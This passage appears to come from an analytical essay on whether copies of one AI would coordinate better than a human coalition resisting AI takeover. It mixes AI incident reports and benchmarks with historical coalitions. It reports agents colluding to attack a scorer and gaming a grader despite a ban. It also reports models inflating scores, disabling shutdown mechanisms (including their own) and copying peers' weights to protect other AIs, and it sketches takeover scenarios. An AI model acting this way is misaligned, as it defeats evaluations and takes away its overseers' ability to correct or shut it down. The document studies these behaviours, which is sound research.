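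Most of the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack fit this common interest. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

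The agents divided up the work with little central direction at first. The one that had opened the board passed its notes to a copy with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. This second agent began assigning work to others, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents with identical tasks formed teams. They also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, which sometimes worked. One agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

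But they did not always trust each other's messages. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and a different agent worried that someone might be doing so maliciously. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages. Copies that were certain of each other's goals would still want protection against mistakes but would have no reason to fear malice.

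Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. This doesn't prove that they shared a goal, because the agents often gave up little. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing, and by giving this up it can raise the chances of N other agents by an amount d each. If it values another agent's success at a fraction a of its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when a × N × d is greater than p. In an invented example with 300 other agents and a gain of one percentage point for each, an agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer if a is above 0.7%, while an agent with a 50% chance should do so only if a is above 17%. An agent that is very unlikely to pass may therefore volunteer even if it cares little about the others.

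Many of the volunteers thought their own runs were nearly hopeless. An agent that had seen its flag by a forbidden route considered itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to disqualify it. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run for an experiment. Other agents urged it to, and it agreed after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

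Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a risky test and then tried to delay it by two hours. A colleague argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators did not confirm that it took part. An agent that valued its colleagues' success as much as its own might have needed convincing that the test would work, but it should not have minded losing its own budget.

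The clearest case of an agent putting itself first is agent 49903, which came close to free-riding. It had proposed that agents leave behind a small program to report on the scorer after they submitted their work, and others took up the idea at some risk to their own tasks. Just before submitting, 49903 deleted its own, more ambitious version because it judged that the program was too likely to make it fail and would teach the group too little.

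There is much less evidence about the agents that stayed out of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 did not. One of them recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent took part but refused on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. We cannot count all the other board users outside the 700 as refusals, because some may have stopped running before the attack started. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board are not evidence for or against loyalty. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

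The incident shows that copies with separate tasks can organise themselves within days when they face the same obstacle. It is weaker evidence that they did so because they were copies. One researcher said the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which may explain much of their behaviour. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, although they were instances of a different model. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records and warned that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

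The agents also had no reason to fight over the result, since any number of them could pass. A group of AIs that won control of factories or computing power would have to decide how to use them, and agents that each cared about their own task might disagree.

### A swarm that split over cheating

A Google DeepMind experiment put copies in more direct competition. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. All were told not to cheat, and they could use a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. Once an agent solved a problem, it was no longer available to the others.

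The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first hour or so. Then one of them found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The method spread through the library and private messages, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the ban |
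| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 used it and 24 opposed it. One opponent stopped proving theorems in protest, another called the conference a sham on the public board, and a third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Several agents, including at least two that had used the trick, proposed technical fixes for the grader.

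These agents had the same parameters and the same instructions, yet in under an hour and a half some of them were working against others. The differences seem to have come from what each agent had seen. Some switched to cheating after they noticed that false proofs were passing the grader and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others switched after cheats repeatedly took problems they had been working on honestly. The model apparently had several aims, such as solving problems, getting credit and obeying the ban, and an agent's circumstances affected which one it acted on. Two copies can therefore have the same aims and still end up on opposite sides.

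This case study covered a single swarm, so the percentages could be quite different in another run. They also aren't comparable with the 90% that joined the attack on Hugging Face, because the models, tasks and rewards were all different. If a future AI had one dominant goal about the world, its copies might have no competing aim, such as obeying a rule, to split over.

The whistleblowers also failed. They could not remove false proofs from the library or punish anyone, and nobody was watching the complaints channel while the swarm ran. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the few agents that thought of alerting a human saw no easy way to do it. Dissent among an AI's copies may therefore do little to help a human coalition unless the dissenters can reach someone who can act.

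### Models that protected other models

A study from the University of California, Berkeley, and UC Santa Cruz suggests that AI models will protect other AIs even when they are different models. If sameness were the main reason AIs help each other, we would expect much less help between different models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it had to assess another AI or manage the files containing that AI's parameters. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other AI down.

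Nobody told the models to prevent another AI's shutdown, but all seven did so at significant rates. They inflated the other AI's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its parameters to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's parameters in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical, rather than acting in secret.

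The models also protected trusted collaborators much more strongly than AIs that had been uncooperative, though even these got some protection. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it did not. A preference for exact copies would not explain these differences. A human coalition might therefore face a group of AIs from several developers, and could underestimate the group's size if it counted only the copies of one model.

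Such a group might still not hold together in a conflict. The models sacrificed little to protect another AI in these scenarios, and they did not have to give up a goal of their own. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models to avoid harm too broadly. If the last is right, models might bend the rules just as readily to save a human colleague's job. Song's team had not yet tested that, so we cannot tell from the results whether the models were favouring other AIs over people.

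## Would copies of one AI work together without loss?

Copies that wanted exactly the same outcome could still get in each other's way. One might not know what another had found, which is a failure of communication. Two that told each other everything might still do the same job twice, which is a failure of teamwork, because they didn't use what they knew to divide up the job and keep to the division. A group can be good at one and bad at the other, so copies would have to be good at both to work together without loss.

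### What one copy can send another

The most complete way to transfer skill is to send the model's parameters, which is how copies are made. The parameters contain everything the model learned in training, but not what a copy has read or done since it started its job. That is in its working context, the running text of instructions, documents and its own reasoning that the model draws on as it writes. If copies kept training on the job, their parameters would hold some of what they learned there. But a copy that replaced its parameters with another copy's would lose what it had learned itself, and there is no reliable way to merge two sets of parameters and keep everything in both.

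A copy can also send its full working context to another copy. The receiver can read the text from the beginning or load the intermediate results that the sender's computer stored while reading it. Either way, the receiver starts with all the context the sender had.

The cheapest option is a short message in ordinary text, which contains only what the sender thought worth mentioning.

The figures below are for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters of one byte each. Its working context is 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model stores 0.4 megabytes of results for each token. The link carries one gigabit per second.

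| What is sent | What the receiver learns | Size | Sending time | Reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Trained skills | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | None |
| Stored results | Everything in the sender's context | 40 gigabytes | 5 minutes 20 seconds | None |
| Full text of the context | The same | 0.4 megabytes | 3 milliseconds | 100,000 tokens |
| Short message | What the sender chose to say | 1.2 kilobytes | 0.01 milliseconds | 300 tokens |

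Inside a data centre, where links can be hundreds of times faster, the parameters would arrive in well under a minute. Over a weak radio link of one megabit per second, they would take three months and the full text about three seconds. Distance adds a delay of up to about a tenth of a second for copies on opposite sides of the world.

Two copies can therefore share everything with a reasonable amount of computation, but a large group can't. Suppose 100 copies each take in 100,000 tokens an hour. To know everything the others knew, each would have to read another 9.9 million tokens an hour, 99 times its own intake. Sending stored results would save the reading, but a model's context can hold only a limited amount. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), passing on context takes agents about as much effort as acting on it. Large groups have to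 rely on summaries, which leave things out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a "coordination tax".

### How identical models misread each other

Two copies with identical parameters read a sentence the same way only if the rest of their contexts also match. But copies mostly need to talk when their contexts differ, so they may still misunderstand each other.

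In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this with six-by-six mazes. They gave two copies of a model different maps, each with about half the squares hidden, that together showed the whole maze. The copies could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both maps. The researchers tested 32 models on 100 mazes each. Nearly all the models did reliably worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

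In one exchange, two copies of xAI's grok-3 both used pairs of numbers for the squares, but one gave the row first and the other read the first number as the column. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same squares in either system, so the copies had no early sign of the mismatch.

Stronger models often prevented such mistakes. OpenAI's o3 opened by explaining its coordinate system and asking for the squares it couldn't see. When o3 wrote only the first message for a pair of weaker models, their results improved substantially. Much of the loss evidently came from missing conventions. An AI could give all its copies the same conventions in advance, as armies do, but without having to train every soldier.

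Being copies helped somewhat. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower in pairs of the same model than in mixed pairs, although both kinds of pairs disagreed about much the same things.

### Two programmers, half the success

Programming tests show that much can still go wrong after a message arrives. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the code. Each agent works on its own version and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two versions and test both features.

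Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to write both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline would occur even with perfect teamwork if each added agent brought another feature that could fail. At the two-agent rate, each feature works about 83% of the time, which would give 57% for three agents and 47% for four, both higher than the larger teams achieved.

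Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find the causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or failed to pass on what mattered |

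About three-quarters of the failures therefore had little to do with getting information across. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the work as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the first agent's version, so it had no way to verify the report. In another case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

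Removing the message channel did not significantly change the agents' success rate. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but this rarely made the finished program work. An enemy who cut the link between these agents would therefore have done them little harm, though cutting it would do more harm to an AI that coordinated well.

Human programmers would probably also struggle if they couldn't see each other's work until the end. A unified AI could give its copies a shared workspace, which would prevent some of these failures.

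### When a team beats a single agent

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The coalition penalty is based on the same kind of comparison.

On average, teams did about as well as single agents (a difference of −0.3%), but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Each step there depended on the one before, and teams wasted effort splitting up jobs that one agent could do in three moves.

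Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. Coordination increased the computing needed for a given level of performance by 58% to 515%, depending on the team's structure.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found no benefit from using teams of copies with two Claude models. Teams of Claude Opus 4.7 scored within the margin of error of a single copy because the lead agent almost never delegated work. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, delegated readily but did no better than a single agent and cost about twice as much.

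A thousand copies can almost certainly achieve more than one, because a single agent works through its steps in order and can't use a thousand times the computing power. The comparisons above don't test this. Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws and gave them a shared forum for coordinating. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while copies that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate copies. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group gained mostly by choosing where to look, and its members rarely depended on each other's work.

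### Which failures have shrunk

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 copies of the same model twelve hours to build a computer game together, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, copies of Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by working mostly in separate files. Only copies of Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

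Copies have also become better at sharing information that only one of them holds. In another of Anthropic's tests, four copies had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong one, but each also held private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the best groups lost some accuracy when the facts were divided among them.

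*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested the models of autumn 2026 on 240 tasks, counting only those that a model could solve alone. When a teammate held a decisive fact without realising it, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drew it out in 91–94% of tests. They were much worse at handling a teammate who pushed for its own share and threatened to leave, scoring 30, 16 and 8 out of 100. The troublesome teammates followed a script and the other teammates were weaker models, so these scores reflect how a model works with outsiders. Copies with a shared goal would rarely put that kind of pressure on each other.

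Copies of one AI can fight each other when their orders conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had used force.

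However, GPT-6 Astra passed only 28.7% of the tests in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, though the pass rate alone can't distinguish poor teamwork from hard tasks. Overall, failures in sharing information have decreased considerably within about a year. The 25% from CooperBench comes from 2025 models, so it would be unwise to treat it as evidence of a lasting weakness of AI.

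### Conventions that spread by copying

Agents can also develop ways of working together that nobody gave them. In May and June 2026, agents in an OpenAI test discovered that they could edit some small German wikis, and used the wikis to pass answers to other agents with the same task. These agents were typically active for about two hours each and remembered nothing afterwards.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied the edits made under 1,201 usernames. If a page had received a fifth of the recent edits, a newcomer had about a one in five chance of writing on it next. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. The agents copied wording in the same way, such as calling the fourth round of a task "R4" or "#4". When the page they were editing and recent edits elsewhere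 favoured different forms, they followed the page 72% of the time.

This gave newcomers a common vocabulary within a day, but only locally. Forms were fairly consistent within a page but differed between pages. The agents never built an index, and 88% of the pages had no link leading to them. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer such a group without access to the models. A human opponent could plant a false procedure this way, at least among agents that don't check who wrote it.

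The agents may have reached some of their agreement without copying each other. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) argues that an agent could work out a meeting place from its task alone. On the evening of 16 June, three agents independently created pages whose names contained "Sector61State5". Two people who lose each other in a city may similarly both go to the main station, and copies of one AI should be better than people at guessing where the other will go.

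### Cutting the links

An enemy can jam a radio signal, cut a cable or disconnect a data centre. Copies with identical goals would then have to act on their last shared plan and guess what the others will do. Each could ask what it would do in another's place, and the guess should be accurate if both know the same facts. In a pricing game, Anthropic found that copies acting as rival sellers kept prices high even after losing every private channel, by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

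But the guess fails when something important has changed for one group without the other knowing. If one group has lost its power supply, the other can't infer that even from a perfect understanding of how the first group thinks. Human partners have the same problem, and they are probably worse at guessing, since each has to imagine a government with different habits and aims.

### Knowledge that stays where it is

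The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is about particular times and places, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions. A unified AI would face the same difficulty if one copy knew that a bridge had become unsafe and another was planning the route.

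In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into transferable records, and it lets the centre process far more of them. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The parties first decide who owns the cafés, then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, and then they divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to the groups that could form.

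If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning her café, since it can't use the café without her. Owning it herself gives the manager something to fall back on if negotiations fail, so she works harder at learning what the neighbourhood wants. If the knowledge can be transferred, ownership by headquarters may be better. Let λ be the factor by which directing both cafés together raises the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value she could achieve alone. Central ownership is then certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For a manager who could achieve half the value alone, owning her café would be better unless central direction made her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable, or headquarters' own effort mattered enough to justify central ownership.

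Copies with a shared goal would need no such incentive, because a local copy would learn about its surroundings whether or not it controlled anything. The only problem Hayek's argument raises for them is the work of moving and reading what each copy knows. A central hub reduces the number of connections, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note. A hundred copies need 100 links to a centre, compared with 9,900 one-way links if each reports to every other. But the centre would still have to read what comes in, which in the earlier example would be 10 million tokens an hour.

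An AI can also put a fully capable copy wherever a decision has to be made, which a government can't do with its best general. That copy would still lack the information that copies elsewhere have, and it might not use that information well even if they shared it. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that even when all the agents know which of them is the expert, they tend to settle on a compromise. Copies with the same training but different information could make the same mistake.

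### Errors that every copy makes

A mistake that comes from the parameters is likely to appear in every copy. Similarity also causes conflicts when copies need to do different things, although it helps them find each other after losing contact. When 30 agents built on one model started work on Anthropic's game at the same time, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In another test, copies competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the system with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

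A second opinion from a copy is less useful when the copies tend to make the same errors. Suppose N copies each estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent estimates, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five. Adding more copies never raises the number above 1/r, which is five here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a group add independent evidence, and whether the group faces such a limit.

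In a conflict, a deception that fooled one copy of a model could fool thousands, even though better models are harder to fool. Anthropic tested models with four sources of information, one of which was sometimes deceptive. As the deception became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

An AI could give its copies different instructions or information to make their errors less alike. Adding different models might work better, but those models might also have different goals, in which case the AI would be closer to leading a coalition.

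### Beside the frictions of a coalition

The comparison below assumes that the copies' goals concern the same object, so that no copy gains by putting its own task first.

| Source of loss | In a human coalition | Among copies with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | A partner saves its own strength | No counterpart |
| Separate peace | A partner accepts terms that suit it | No counterpart |
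| Secrets | Partners hide intelligence from each other | No reason to hide it, but copies may overlook what matters |
| Command | Governments compete for control | No competition, but copies must still settle who decides |
| Broken promises | Bad faith or failure | Failure only |
| Misunderstandings | Different languages, equipment and procedures | Different contexts |
| Cut links | Partners guess at each other's plans | Copies guess too, probably better |
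| Shared errors | Partners may catch each other's mistakes | Probably worse |

The coalition frictions that copies of one AI would avoid all come from conflicting interests. The copies would still face those that come from not knowing what a colleague knows or is doing. In the row on shared errors, the humans have the advantage, provided that the coalition partners listen to each other.

An AI can also use a single copy when a job goes better with one than with four, while the governments in a coalition can't merge temporarily when a task is hard to divide. The AI's losses should therefore be smaller than the worst results for agent teams suggest, though probably not zero. In the earlier example, the humans were just behind the AI, at 38.4 to 40. If poor coordination reduced the copies' strength by only 5%, to 38, the humans would be just ahead.

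## Have partners who faced elimination held together?

People who expect an AI to unite humanity, as Reagan expected an alien invasion to, think partners' conflicting interests would stop mattering once defeat meant destruction for everyone. No coalition has faced that threat. The closest precedents are coalitions against a power that had already annexed some of its neighbours and seemed likely to annex the rest. If the threat of elimination unites partners, these coalitions should have held together better than most.

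### The Greek cities against Persia

In 481 BC, as the Persian king Xerxes prepared to invade Greece, his heralds asked Greek cities for earth and water, the tokens of submission. The cities that meant to resist held a congress and agreed to end their wars with each other, including a bitter one between Athens and the nearby island of Aegina. The monument that the victors set up at Delphi names 31 peoples who fought Persia, though Greece had several hundred city-states.

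Most of the detail comes from Herodotus, who wrote about fifty years later. By then the outcome was known, and cities that had stayed out had good reason to make their decision sound more justified.

| City or region | What it did | Reason, according to Herodotus |
|---|---|---|
| Argos | Stayed out | Sparta had recently killed about 6,000 of its men and would not give it half of the command |
| Syracuse | Sent no forces | Its ruler, Gelon, wanted to command; he also faced an attack from Carthage |
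| Corcyra | Sent 60 ships that never arrived | It blamed the wind, but was waiting to see who won |
| Thessaly | Went over to Persia | The allies gave up the mountain pass that protected it |
| Phocis | Resisted | Its old enemies, the Thessalians, were on the Persian side |

Quarrels among the Greeks explain several of these choices better than their views of Persia do. Herodotus thought the Phocians would have joined Xerxes if the Thessalians had fought him.

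Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, describes military cooperation as a transaction in which states want compensation for the burdens of joining, such as a share of the spoils or a say in strategy. Gelon offered 200 warships and 20,000 infantry, more than most of the cities that fought Persia could supply. In return he demanded command of the whole war, then reduced his demand to command of either the army or the fleet. Sparta and Athens refused both, even though the invasion was months away. Gelon then sent three ships to Delphi with a large sum of money and orders to submit on his behalf if the Persians won.

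Athens made the opposite choice about command. It provided nearly half the fleet at the battle of Salamis, but let a Spartan lead because the other allies refused to serve under an Athenian. Athens also had less to gain by surrendering than most cities. Athenians had helped burn the Persian provincial capital at Sardis and had killed Persian envoys. In 490 BC they had seen a Persian army burn Eretria, which had also helped at Sardis, and deport its people.

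Even so, the alliance almost broke up before Salamis. The commanders from the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula, wanted to sail home and defend the isthmus that led to it, which would have left the Athenian refugees on Salamis unprotected. The Athenian commander, Themistocles, threatened to take his people and their ships to Italy if the fleet withdrew. The threat worked because the others could not defend their coast without those ships.

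The threat of Persian conquest held a core of Greek cities together for about two years, long enough to defeat the invasion. Most Greeks did not join them, and within about twenty years Athens and Sparta were fighting each other.

### Qin and the six kingdoms

In the Chinese case, the state of Qin conquered every possible partner between 230 and 221 BC. Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi fell in that order, and Qin's king became the first emperor of China. The six kingdoms together had far more land and people than Qin when the struggle began more than a century earlier. They had also shown they could combine against it. Qi, Han and Wei forced Qin to hand back territory in 296 BC, and five kingdoms beat a Qin army in 247 BC.

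The alliances against Qin never lasted, and their members kept attacking each other. In 284 BC several members joined Qin in attacking Qi, which had just annexed a smaller neighbour and looked like the greater danger. In 260 BC, while Qin was besieging a huge Zhao army, Zhao asked Qi for grain. An adviser told the king of Qi that Zhao protected his country as lips protect the teeth, but the king sent nothing. According to traditional accounts, Qin killed 400,000 of the soldiers after they surrendered. The number is probably exaggerated, but the defeat crippled Zhao, and nine years later Yan attacked it, hoping that too few men were left to defend it.

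Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) uses the Qin conquest to argue that an aggressor can overcome two obstacles that, in a common view in political science, make attempts to dominate a group of states defeat themselves. The first is that other states combine against the aggressor, and the second is that each conquest takes more resources and yields less than the last. In Hui's account, the aggressor can split its opponents by offering some of them gains or safety. It can lie, bribe and use terror, which often takes fewer resources than fighting. It can also reform its own government so that it raises more soldiers and taxes, and extracts more from the land it conquers.

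Hui also pointed out that a state that wants to survive doesn't have to fight beside others. It can declare neutrality, leave the fighting to its neighbours, buy off the aggressor, join it or submit. Each may be the safest choice for one state, but each makes the aggressor stronger relative to the states that remain. A state that has reformed itself also needs allies less, so it doesn't have to share what it wins and has fewer partners who could desert it, and a unified AI would have the same advantage.

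The state of Qi, which lay farthest from Qin, took no part in the last joint attack on Qin, in 241 BC. According to the traditional history, Qin bribed Qi's chief minister, who persuaded the king neither to help the other states nor to prepare for war. Qin conquered Qi last, in 221 BC, almost without a fight. One account says Qin promised the king an estate if he surrendered, but then sent him into exile, where he starved.

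Yan was closer to the fighting and recognised the danger, but too late to do much about it. In 227 BC its crown prince sent an assassin to kill the king of Qin. When the attempt failed, Yan fought alongside what was left of Zhao, and Qin beat them both. The king of Yan then tried to appease Qin by ordering the death of the crown prince, his own son, but Qin annexed Yan four years later.

By 230 BC, an alliance of all six kingdoms might have lost to Qin even if every member had stayed loyal. The kingdoms had better chances decades earlier, when Qin was weaker, but each could still reasonably see a neighbour as the more urgent threat.

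### Two decades of coalitions against France

From 1792 to 1815, France fought seven European coalitions, by the usual count. Its four strongest opponents, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, did not all fight it at the same time until August 1813. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck, 2001) lists how many years each country spent at war with France: 22 for Britain, 13½ for Russia, 13 for Austria, 10 each for Spain and Portugal, and 8 for Prussia.

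Whiteneck was answering the political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, who had argued that the continental states mostly failed to combine against Napoleon. They thought staying out was tolerable because Napoleon rewarded states that did so and credibly threatened those that didn't. Whiteneck objected that most governments came to terms with Napoleon only after losing battles. Austria did so after its defeats of 1800 and 1805, Prussia after Jena in 1806 and Russia after Friedland in 1807. He saw them as beaten states waiting for another chance, since they usually returned to the coalition when they could.

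To explain when they returned, Whiteneck ranked the outcomes for a continental state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In his model, France always does better by threatening than by offering rewards. A threatened state without British support gets 2 if it stays out and 1 if it joins the coalition. If Britain commits money, ships and troops, the state gets 1 if it stays out and 4 if it joins. The rankings are his judgements, but the British commitment did grow. Subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–12, and from 1808 Britain also kept an army fighting in Spain and Portugal.

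Whiteneck's argument fits Austria, which repeatedly went back to war, but Whiteneck underrates what France could offer. Austria received most of Venice's territory when it made peace in 1797. In the winter of 1805–6, Prussia accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, from Napoleon. After making peace in 1807, Russia took Finland from Sweden with French approval.

Prussia's first exit, in 1795, also had a lot to do with its partners. Prussia, Austria and Russia were dividing what remained of Poland, and the Prussian government wanted troops in the east to secure its share. Poland was the one large European state that disappeared in those years, and France's enemies destroyed it, so a Prussian minister could reasonably worry more about Russia than about France.

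For the great powers, losing to France usually meant losing land. Prussia gave up about half of its territory in 1807 but kept its king and a small army. Hui (2010), in *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*, describes this as the opposite of the Chinese pattern, since European wars were rarely total and defeated states usually survived to fight again. A government that expects to survive has less reason to fight to the end, but it can also try again, which the kingdoms that Qin conquered could not do. France's opponents formed six more coalitions after the first.

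The last coalitions against Napoleon were much more united than the earlier ones, although their members did not have more to lose when they formed. In 1812 Prussia and Austria supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. They changed sides in 1813, after he had lost most of his army there. By then France was less dangerous than it had been for years, but it was also much easier to beat.

### How often one power came to dominate

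Three cases could mislead, especially since two of them are famous because the coalition won. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, looked at a wider range. They wanted to test the theory that when one state threatens to dominate a group of states, the others combine to stop it. Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, so they assembled eight studies of other places and periods:

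- the ancient Middle East under Assyria
- Greece and Persia
- Greece and the rise of Rome
- the expansion of the Roman Republic
- ancient India
- China before and during the Qin conquest
- the Americas from 1400 to 1800
- East Asia from 1300 to 1900

They report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. In *Looking for Balance*, Chan reads the history of many of the same regions the same way.

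The result is a reason not to assume that a common danger produces a winning coalition, but it is weaker evidence about whether partners hold together. A would-be hegemon can win because its opponents never combined, or because they did and were too weak. Kaufman and his co-editors accepted that the states might have resisted as the theory predicts and still lost. They also chose cases to fill a gap in the research, so we can't use the book to estimate how often a coalition of threatened states succeeds.

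They give several reasons why resistance might fail. Distant states are tempted to free-ride on frontier states, which may prefer mild domination to the risk of annihilation. Several powers may want to dominate at once, and a coalition against one can make it easier for another to succeed. A conqueror that governs well can draw more soldiers and money from each territory it takes. Its rivals could copy its methods, but powerful people at home resist reforms that threaten them.

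Some obstacles have made conquest harder. Kaufman and colleagues note that the sea was an important barrier to Persia's expansion into Greece. People with a strong local identity also tend to resist a distant ruler and to rebel after a conquest. And as an empire grows, it can meet new opponents from outside the original contest. Russia and the United States, for example, helped to stop would-be hegemons in modern Europe. A coalition of all humanity could not get such help, because nobody would be left outside it. Distance would also protect its members less against an opponent that can act through computer networks.

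### When a common danger binds partners

These cases suggest that partners facing elimination hold together if they recognise the danger in time, believe that they all face it, and fear the common opponent more than they fear each other.

| Coalition | Did partners recognise the danger in time? | Did they think it fell on all? | Did they fear the opponent more than each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
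| Greek cities | Yes, about a year before the invasion | Many thought they could live under Persia | The members did; Argos did not |
| Six kingdoms | Mostly too late | Qi thought it was safe | Rarely |
| States against France | Yes, from the 1790s | Most expected to survive with less land | Not reliably until 1813 |

The table gives a rough judgement for each group, and members of the same group often differed. It also leaves out whether resistance looked likely to work, which mattered in all three cases. The Thessalians asked for help, then changed sides when the allied army marched away. Prussia and Austria turned on Napoleon when he was weak. A government that is sure it faces destruction can still surrender if it thinks fighting would only bring destruction sooner.

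The conditions can also conflict. An opponent is easiest to beat before it has done much harm, but at that stage its potential victims have little evidence that it threatens them. This problem could be worse with an AI than with Qin, whose neighbours could at least see its armies. Governments might have to act against a system that had attacked nobody and was still earning some of them money.

They would also have to agree on who the opponent was. The Greeks, despite their many disagreements, all knew that the army crossing into Europe was Persian. If an American model broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might suspect the American government, and Washington might have trouble proving that nobody had ordered it. The two governments would then prepare to fight each other while the AI went on working against both.

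### Would it help if nobody could survive defeat?

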